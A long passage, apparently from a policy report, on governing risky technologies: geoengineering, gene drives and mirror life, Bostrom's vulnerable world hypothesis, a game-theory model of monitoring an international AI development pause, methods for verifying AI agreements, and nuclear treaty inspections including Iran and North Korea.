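No existing procedure comes close to a binding world vote. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research had no legal force, but scientists kept to it, partly because the field was small and depended on a few funders. After the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' conclusions into rules for the institutions it funded, then relaxed those rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

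Governments still control risky biology research mainly through funding. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) declared that some research should never take place, at home or abroad. According to NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026), the policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities, and tightens review and reporting for life sciences research generally. A funding ban can stop an American grant to a foreign laboratory, but it can't stop a laboratory that another government or a private donor pays for.

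Treaties bind governments more firmly, but they take effect slowly. In 2012 a private project spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off Canada in an attempt to feed plankton, revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The next year the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would forbid fertilising the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. The parties could extend it to other kinds of marine geoengineering. But the amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. By 2025 only a handful had accepted it. It also concerns material placed in the sea, so it would not cover aerosols sprayed into the stratosphere.

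Nearly every state is a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2010 the parties invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. People often call this decision a moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and the United States never ratified the convention.

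Meanwhile, companies, funders and individual legislatures are making the practical decisions. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After it launched some from Mexico, the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particles, announced $60 million of investment in October 2025. In the same year ARIA, the British funder behind the crisis simulations, began a research programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments. Florida made geoengineering a crime that year. None of the projects could cool the planet noticeably.

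Gene drives more directly raise the question of who should consent. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. It might make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, but it might also damage ecosystems. Some campaigners wanted a moratorium, but in 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to assess each release separately and, where appropriate, to seek the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect. This gives a say to some of the people affected as well as to those able to carry out a release. However, mosquitoes cross borders, and a village cannot consent on behalf of a neighboring country.

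### Mirror life

Biologists have a chance to settle this question for mirror bacteria before anybody can build one. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost exclusively one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might miss a mirror bacterium, because they evolved to recognise natural molecules, and that most antibiotics would not work on it. People might develop new drugs for themselves, but probably could not protect every other species and the environment.

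Nobody has made a mirror organism. The World Health Organization (WHO) thinks one is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their recommendations, listed in slides from the US National Academies, include continuing related research on mirror molecules for medicine and on synthetic cells, and considering rules for the technologies that lead towards mirror life. WHO reports that some scientists would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a mirror cell build its own proteins.

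The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the people behind the warning had worked on creating mirror life themselves before they decided against it. A vote limited to active laboratories would exclude these people. There may now be no such laboratories, since *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

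This case is easier than AI or nuclear weapons because restraint means giving up little. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists may be able to make enough of the useful mirror molecules without it. But the restraint is voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, and no treaty specifically forbids it. The international working group described on the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page was still drafting recommendations for governments in mid-2026. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a large Chinese research institute. They serve in a personal capacity but are well placed to influence what laboratories do.

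The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some scientists saw little sense in calling for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. An article by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) cites a researcher named Perrin, who thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs available. Both complaints are reasonable, and scientists can investigate them without making a mirror bacterium. But waiting for proof also carries a risk. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026, as Ireland recounts, that continued progress could increase the range of actors able to attempt to create mirror life, which in the model of the unilateralist's curse means more chances for someone to misjudge the danger.

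Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists who warned about mirror life, told AAI that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Taken literally, this would require unanimity, but until governments forbid mirror life, a single laboratory that disagrees can go ahead. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that any system of rules has to expect violators. With other dangerous technologies, later defences can limit the harm violators do, but there may be no such defences against mirror life. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, therefore want governments to act before anyone creates it.

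### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. If such a technology became easy to use, voluntary restraint would not be enough.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, people would have wondered what it was hiding. Sooner or later somebody would have worked out the method, and somebody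 who opposed the ban might have published it on principle.

According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm themselves. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

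Different black balls would need different remedies. One kind would give many people an incentive to each do a little damage, which is a tragedy of the commons, and another would give an advantage to whichever state struck first. Bostrom thinks strong global governance could deal with both by making states keep agreements even when they have powerful reasons not to. The cheap nuclear bomb would also require "preventive policing", the ability to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds.

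Persuasion would do little against that last danger. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization is uncertain by three to six orders of magnitude. A halving is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5 to 10 percent of that range.

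In his deliberately disturbing illustration of preventive policing, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch for suspicious activity, and officers check whatever the systems flag. At $140 a person, this would cost a little over a trillion dollars a year. He argues that states might have only days or hours of warning, so they would have to build at least the capacity for such surveillance in advance, perhaps leaving it mostly unused.

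### Abuse, error and a way back

A system that could stop every attack could also stop every revolt, and Bostrom acknowledges that its surveillance could protect despots and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show that there was a better way. He discusses these dangers only briefly, saying that they are already well known, and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them.

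Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The online essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but the argument needs only a very small number. Bostrom suggests more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. The stronger objection is that nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, while states have abused surveillance many times.

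The hypothesis also applies less to contested decisions than it first seems to. Bostrom argues for the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as destroying a city, but sensible people support cooling the planet or releasing a gene drive. A world authority could enforce a decision on these, but it would not necessarily decide well. Concentrating power gives up the main advantage of having several independent judges, since a single ruler in the model errs about five times as often as a majority vote of five judges.

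Even a good procedure will sometimes forbid something it should allow. If five people decide by majority vote on each of ten good technologies, there is a 27 percent chance that they reject at least one. Without a way to reverse the decision, people lose the benefit permanently. They may never find out that the ban was a mistake, because it also prevents the experience that would show this.

Several proposals try to limit these dangers. Bostrom prefers narrower measures where they are enough, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that not everyone needs a machine to make it. He would also slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better detection of disease outbreaks. Weitzman adds a court to his assembly, and would ideally have countries agree on the voting threshold before they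 know who will want to use geoengineering. The scientists who warned against mirror life left their recommendation open to reversal if better evidence emerged.

Regular review can correct a mistaken ban, but it also gives harmful proposals another chance. If the five actors vote again on everything they have rejected, using entirely fresh evidence, the chance that a good step remains forbidden falls from 3.1 to 0.1 percent, while the chance that a harmful one gets through rises from 3.1 to 6.1 percent. If lifting a ban takes four votes instead of three, the figures are 0.6 and 3.4 percent. Requiring one more vote to lift a ban than to allow a step initially therefore corrects most mistaken bans at little extra risk. If lifting a ban took all five votes, any one actor could keep it in force, and more than half of the wrongly forbidden good steps would stay forbidden.

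## How much monitoring does an agreement need?

Whatever voting rule governments choose, a ban protects nobody if the outvoted side carries on in secret. Each government will want evidence that the others are complying, but gathering it costs money and exposes secrets. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims instead to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the better strategy.

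Even this modest aim is hard to achieve. Monitoring must have a real chance of catching a cheat while the other parties can still respond, and it must be cheap and discreet enough for governments to accept.

### The odds that deter a cheat

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out these limits for a pause between two rival AI powers, one six months ahead of the other. Both stop developing more capable systems but continue their safety research. Either could secretly continue development and attempt a breakout, a move to gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement. The outcomes have the same values for both countries.

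| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these values from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, and the two countries share it equally unless a breakout succeeds. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A pause that both countries keep is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

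Without monitoring this is a prisoners' dilemma, because a country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Suppose that a country that discovers its rival's breakout in time restarts its own programme. The cheat then gets only 1.0, the value of a race. If the chance of discovery in time is q, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That equals 2.5, the value of both pausing, when q is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, so a country does better to comply if the chance is higher than that.

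Discovery comes in time if it falls within the response window, the period in which the other country can still respond before the cheat's advantage becomes decisive. In Gan's example, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. Monitors find a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they find nothing in w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w. For a 12-month window, that is 0.383/12, or 0.032 a month. At this rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, but the risk of discovery within the window is still enough to deter one.

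Each country also has to agree to pay for monitoring, which Gan assumes costs each of them 27 times the monthly rate. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will spend more than 1.5, which caps the rate at 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. An agreement is possible at any rate between 0.032 and 0.056, but even then each country will race if it expects the other to.

Deterrence of this kind costs little, but the agreement depends on neither government attempting a breakout, because it offers little protection if one does. A breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the lowest rate that deters, and 51 percent of the time at the highest rate the two countries would pay for. Cutting that to 10 percent would take a rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times the most they would pay for.

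A government might still attempt a breakout if it wanted victory more than its rival realised. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, with the other values unchanged, deterring it would take a 50 percent chance of discovery, or 0.058 findings a month. That is just above the cap, so there would be no agreement.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, or picking up what the leader already knows. As the gap closes, less is left to pick up, and the follower has to rely on its own research.

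That research gets faster as computing power grows. The pause in Gan's model stops research on more capable systems but not the installation of new chips, and computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles only when computing power quadruples, so it doubles once a year. The follower's capability and the visible gap between the two countries stay the same during the pause, but a follower that breaks out late has more chips than one that breaks out early, so it catches up sooner.

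| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556).

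Detection has to get faster as the pause goes on, because the follower needs less time to catch up. A system that reliably found breakouts within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would catch up in 8.6 months and the warning would come too late. A slow government response also shortens the time that cooperation can last. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, cooperation holds only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

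In the model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The model stops there because a breakout after that point could not succeed before the pause ends, so it does not predict that cooperation then fails. If the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement.

Gan suggests another way to gain time. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and the monitors can confirm it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to both, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The window shrinks because computing power grows, so the model implies that freezing the number of chips as well would keep it from shrinking, at least for chips that inspectors knew about. Such a freeze would not be simple to enforce.

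### How far to trust the dates

The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it holds whenever computing power keeps growing during the pause and speeds up research. Whether the window shrinks too soon for an agreement to be useful depends on Gan's numbers.

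Closer rivals have much less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even if it started six months behind, so no agreement could begin at Gan's baseline cost, though one could at half that cost. If the two countries were level in capability too, a secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once, and how long cooperation lasted would depend on how big a lead is decisive. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but would never start if a six-month lead is enough.

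The threat to restart also has to be believable, and it may not be if a race is too dangerous. In the example the threat is believable, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But in Gan's fuller simulation a race has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe, so a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join in. A follower that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause gains so little that cooperation ends within days.

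Gan also assumes that the follower wins once it passes the paused leader, which makes cooperation look harder. In the simulation, however, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the pause is much easier to keep than it appears from the dates.

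Gan's monitors also never raise a false alarm, but real ones would. A mistaken report could set off the race the agreement was meant to prevent. More sensitive monitoring is likely to cause this more often, unless the parties can question a finding before they act on it.

### When inspection is itself a threat

The monitoring cost in the model covers only resources. Gan acknowledges that this leaves out an obstacle the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in 2020 to explain why arms control is so rare. A state proves that it is complying by letting its rival look, but what the rival sees may also help it attack. Inspectors who count the missiles at a base learn where the base is and how its owner protects it. Vaynman adds in a Belfer Center seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, that monitoring can reveal other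 military capabilities.

If a state reveals too little about its weapons, its rival can't be sure that it is complying. If it reveals too much, the balance of power may shift so far that the rival breaks the deal to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no amount of openness avoids both problems, so the two sides keep arming even though both would save by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

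By Gan's figures, which are only a rough guide, no agreement is possible if the monitoring cost rises from 27 to more than 47, so the exposure of secrets could prevent an agreement by raising that cost by about three quarters. Leaks could also shorten the response window. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so inspectors who brought the leader's methods home would shorten it.

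The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use, but states have still managed to limit rockets, aircraft and ships, which all have civilian counterparts. Agreement depends more on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also deeply embedded, a close look exposes a lot of information unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is hardest when a technology has both features.

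AI seems hard to monitor because its harmless and dangerous uses are hard to tell apart, and because inspections would expose unrelated work. The same chips in the same building can train a translation system one week and a system for planning cyberattacks the next, and a single company may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. An inspector can't tell these jobs apart by looking at the hardware, and would see a lot of information about other customers while trying.

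One way to protect secrets during inspections is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. The host lets inspectors into a site but may cover equipment, limit where they go or remove papers unrelated to the agreement. It must then show them in some other way that whatever it has hidden does not break the agreement. This protects secrets that the host can separate from the evidence inspectors need, but it helps less when the evidence is itself secret, such as the design of a warhead that inspectors must confirm is real.

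Engineers have developed instruments that reveal only the agreed fact. For example, a device can measure the radiation from a sealed container and show a green light if the radiation matches a warhead's, without displaying the measurements. Both sides then have to trust the device. The inspected country may fear that it secretly stores data, and the inspectors may fear that the country has rigged the light. The two sides can build several copies together, choose one at random for the inspection and take others apart to check for tampering, but this requires years of joint work before the first inspection.

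In the essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that domestic and international politics have blocked strong nuclear verification more often than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. But an article in War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or unrest, can make such agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign agreements with light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

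### What inspectors could check about AI

An agreement on AI needs claims that somebody can check, and "we are developing AI responsibly" is too vague to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists more concrete claims, such as where computing resources are, whether a developer uses them to train or run models, where its training data comes from, and whether it has followed agreed safety procedures.

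*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, oversight-based approaches rely on people with access, proof-based approaches on records that an outsider can test, and infrastructure-based approaches on devices in or around the computers. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others. The main proposals from other researchers fit roughly into the same three categories.

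| What to check | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors count them and compare sales records | Chips identify themselves with a digital signature | Reply times limit how far away a chip can be |
| Data centres | Satellites look for large sites and inspectors visit them | Operators keep logs that they cannot alter unnoticed | Meters record power use and network traffic |
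| Training runs | Inspectors question staff and read records | Inspectors re-run samples of the logged work | Devices record what enters and leaves a cluster |
| Deployed models | Outside evaluators test them | Signed records show which model ran | Sealed processors run only approved software |
| Readiness | Usable now where governments grant access | Partly usable, but unproven for frontier training | Some checks within about a year, most others still in development |

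### Oversight by people

Some monitoring doesn't need the suspected country's permission. Satellites, for example, can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment of a large data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. It separates methods that need the suspected country's approval from those that need little or no help from it.

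Remote detection has limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The estimate comes from a single analysis of public information, and the paper acknowledges that it does not closely examine deliberate concealment. It is also unclear from the estimate how much smaller a site would have to be to escape notice.

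In Gan's model, the follower's own research proceeds as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. If the leader had the equivalent of a million H100s, the follower could break out with about 17,000, which is slightly above the detectable size. A follower that spread the work over smaller sites might fall below it. Finding hidden data centres may therefore require human sources and intelligence on chip sales as well as satellites. The UN brief recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can confirm or contradict what their employers claim.

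Inspectors on site could learn much more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could ask questions, examine equipment and search records. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a declared site, and it needs no new technology. But this approach is also the most exposed to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because inspectors who can move around a laboratory will see more than the agreement covers. Wagman points out that independent evaluators working inside companies may show what happens in one laboratory without assuring Beijing that no American laboratory is continuing in secret.

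### Proof without disclosure

Proof-based methods are designed to expose no more than the agreement requires. Suppose the chips in a data centre save occasional snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), and the developer records the data and settings used between snapshots. An inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If each result matches the next snapshot, the record is probably genuine, and the inspector can use it to check whether the training stayed within the rules. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests doing this on hardware that both sides trust, so that the code, weights and data don't have to leave it.

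Inspectors can check a small sample because deterrence does not require certainty. If a forbidden run covers 40 stretches of the record and inspectors repeat one stretch in a hundred, they have a 33 percent chance of hitting at least one of the 40, slightly more than Gan's example requires. But this works only for computers that appear in the record. A state with a secret stock of chips could keep accurate logs for its other machines and train on the secret ones, so proofs about training must be combined with a reliable count of chips.

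Cryptography could in principle remove the need to repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof shows an outsider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already provide such proofs without revealing a model's weights or data. For deployed models, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Producing a proof for an entire frontier training run is much harder. Existing zero-knowledge systems have mostly covered running or lightly adjusting models with up to about 13 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

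A commercial technique called confidential computing is closer to use. The processor runs a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't see into, and signs a statement of what it ran. An article in Lawfare argues that this is probably enough to start with. It cites a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, and says the same approach could work at scale today. But a pilot among willing partners does not show that the method would withstand tampering by a determined government with physical control of the machines. Both sides would also have to trust the processor's designer, which is awkward when most advanced AI chips come from American companies.

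### Devices in and around the chips

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that problem by looking for a way to record what goes into and out of a group of AI chips without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. It also describes other proposals, including small components that monitor the traffic between a chip and its memory, and tamper-proof enclosures around the chips. Network devices have the advantage that engineers can attach them to existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends this kind of retrofittable system for agreements between rival states.

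Checks on where chips are will probably come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year for checking a chip's location, who is using it and whether the use is permitted. The American government would use them to enforce its own export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor an international agreement. A rival country is less likely to welcome these methods if they are first used to deny it chips.

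Researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest about how soon the remaining verification methods will be ready. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. It also finds that rules on AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years with a serious effort. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sets out six layers of verification and warns that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The Oxford timetable depends on somebody doing this work, so both papers can be right.

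In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) disclaims expertise but argues that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, since it is easier to confirm that a building is idle than to confirm what its computers are running. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work. This matters for Gan's consent condition, because governments are more likely to accept a pause that leaves them most of AI's ordinary benefits.

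Monitoring chips will not be enough for a long pause if researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. Each improvement reduces the computing power needed for a dangerous training run, so a limit that inspectors can enforce today may miss such runs in a few years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore also considers how to verify limits on research into algorithms and data. This is harder, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, and inspectors would have to examine the work that companies and governments most want to keep secret.

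## What have the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties achieved?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union went on to hide a programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Governments later set up an inspectorate for chemical weapons. One already existed for nuclear weapons, which are easier to monitor because making them takes large plants and rare materials, while a few people can work on biological or chemical weapons in an ordinary laboratory.

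### The nuclear bargain

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons went much further than anything governments have accepted since. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal of 1946, a UN authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and every plant that made material for bombs. A study excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* attributes the plan's support to fear of atomic war and the horror of World War II. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States took to the UN, and both countries went on building bombs.

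The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves uranium mines and nuclear plants under national control. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council, and they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

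The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, install cameras and seals, and look for anything missing. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It applies the idea of a response window by timing its checks according to how fast a state could turn each material into a weapon. Highly enriched uranium could go into a bomb within weeks, so inspectors should check it every month. Low-enriched uranium would take about a year, so a yearly check is enough.

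An audit of this kind can't find material that a state never declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty and had a clean record until 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. The inspectors discovered, with a defector's help, that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads when they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. The inspectors then dismantled the programme.

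The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on research, uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

Better inspections help only if governments believe the results. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search after the invasion found no evidence of one either.

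North Korea is the main case in which the inspectors themselves raised the alarm. It joined the treaty in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992, and their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection and announced that it was leaving, but suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the treaty's three-month notice period ended. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until 2002, when Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but this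 has made no difference to North Korea's arsenal.

### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). IAEA inspectors followed up and found violations, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions.

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program and intensive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The deal therefore worked by giving other countries more time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018, arguing that the limits were too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then abandoned them in stages as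 American sanctions tightened.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. According to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency's head has warned that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also does not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to see it.

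In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. The United States and Israel had struck again in February and killed the country's supreme leader. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep its findings confidential. This is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a state that expects an air raid has a reason to hide its sites from inspectors whether or not it is building a bomb.

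Western governments reject the argument. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. In the previous quarter, inspectors had seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. On 23 November the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *Iran has prepared several bills on leaving the NPT*, quoted the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee as saying that the bills were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders.

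The dispute also kept the NPT's review conference in May 2026 from agreeing on a final document. The parties hold these conferences about every five years and try to adopt a document by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. Russia had objected in 2022 to wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the United States had objected in 2015 to a proposed conference on the Middle East.

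Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document and most parties still supported the treaty. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional quarrels.

### American and Russian limits

The NPT does not limit the size of the five recognised nuclear arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited theirs in a series of treaties with each other. START I, in force from 1994, let each side inspect the other's bases, sometimes at short notice. Each side could also keep inspectors permanently outside certain missile factories to check any vehicle big enough to hold a missile. Each side also watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

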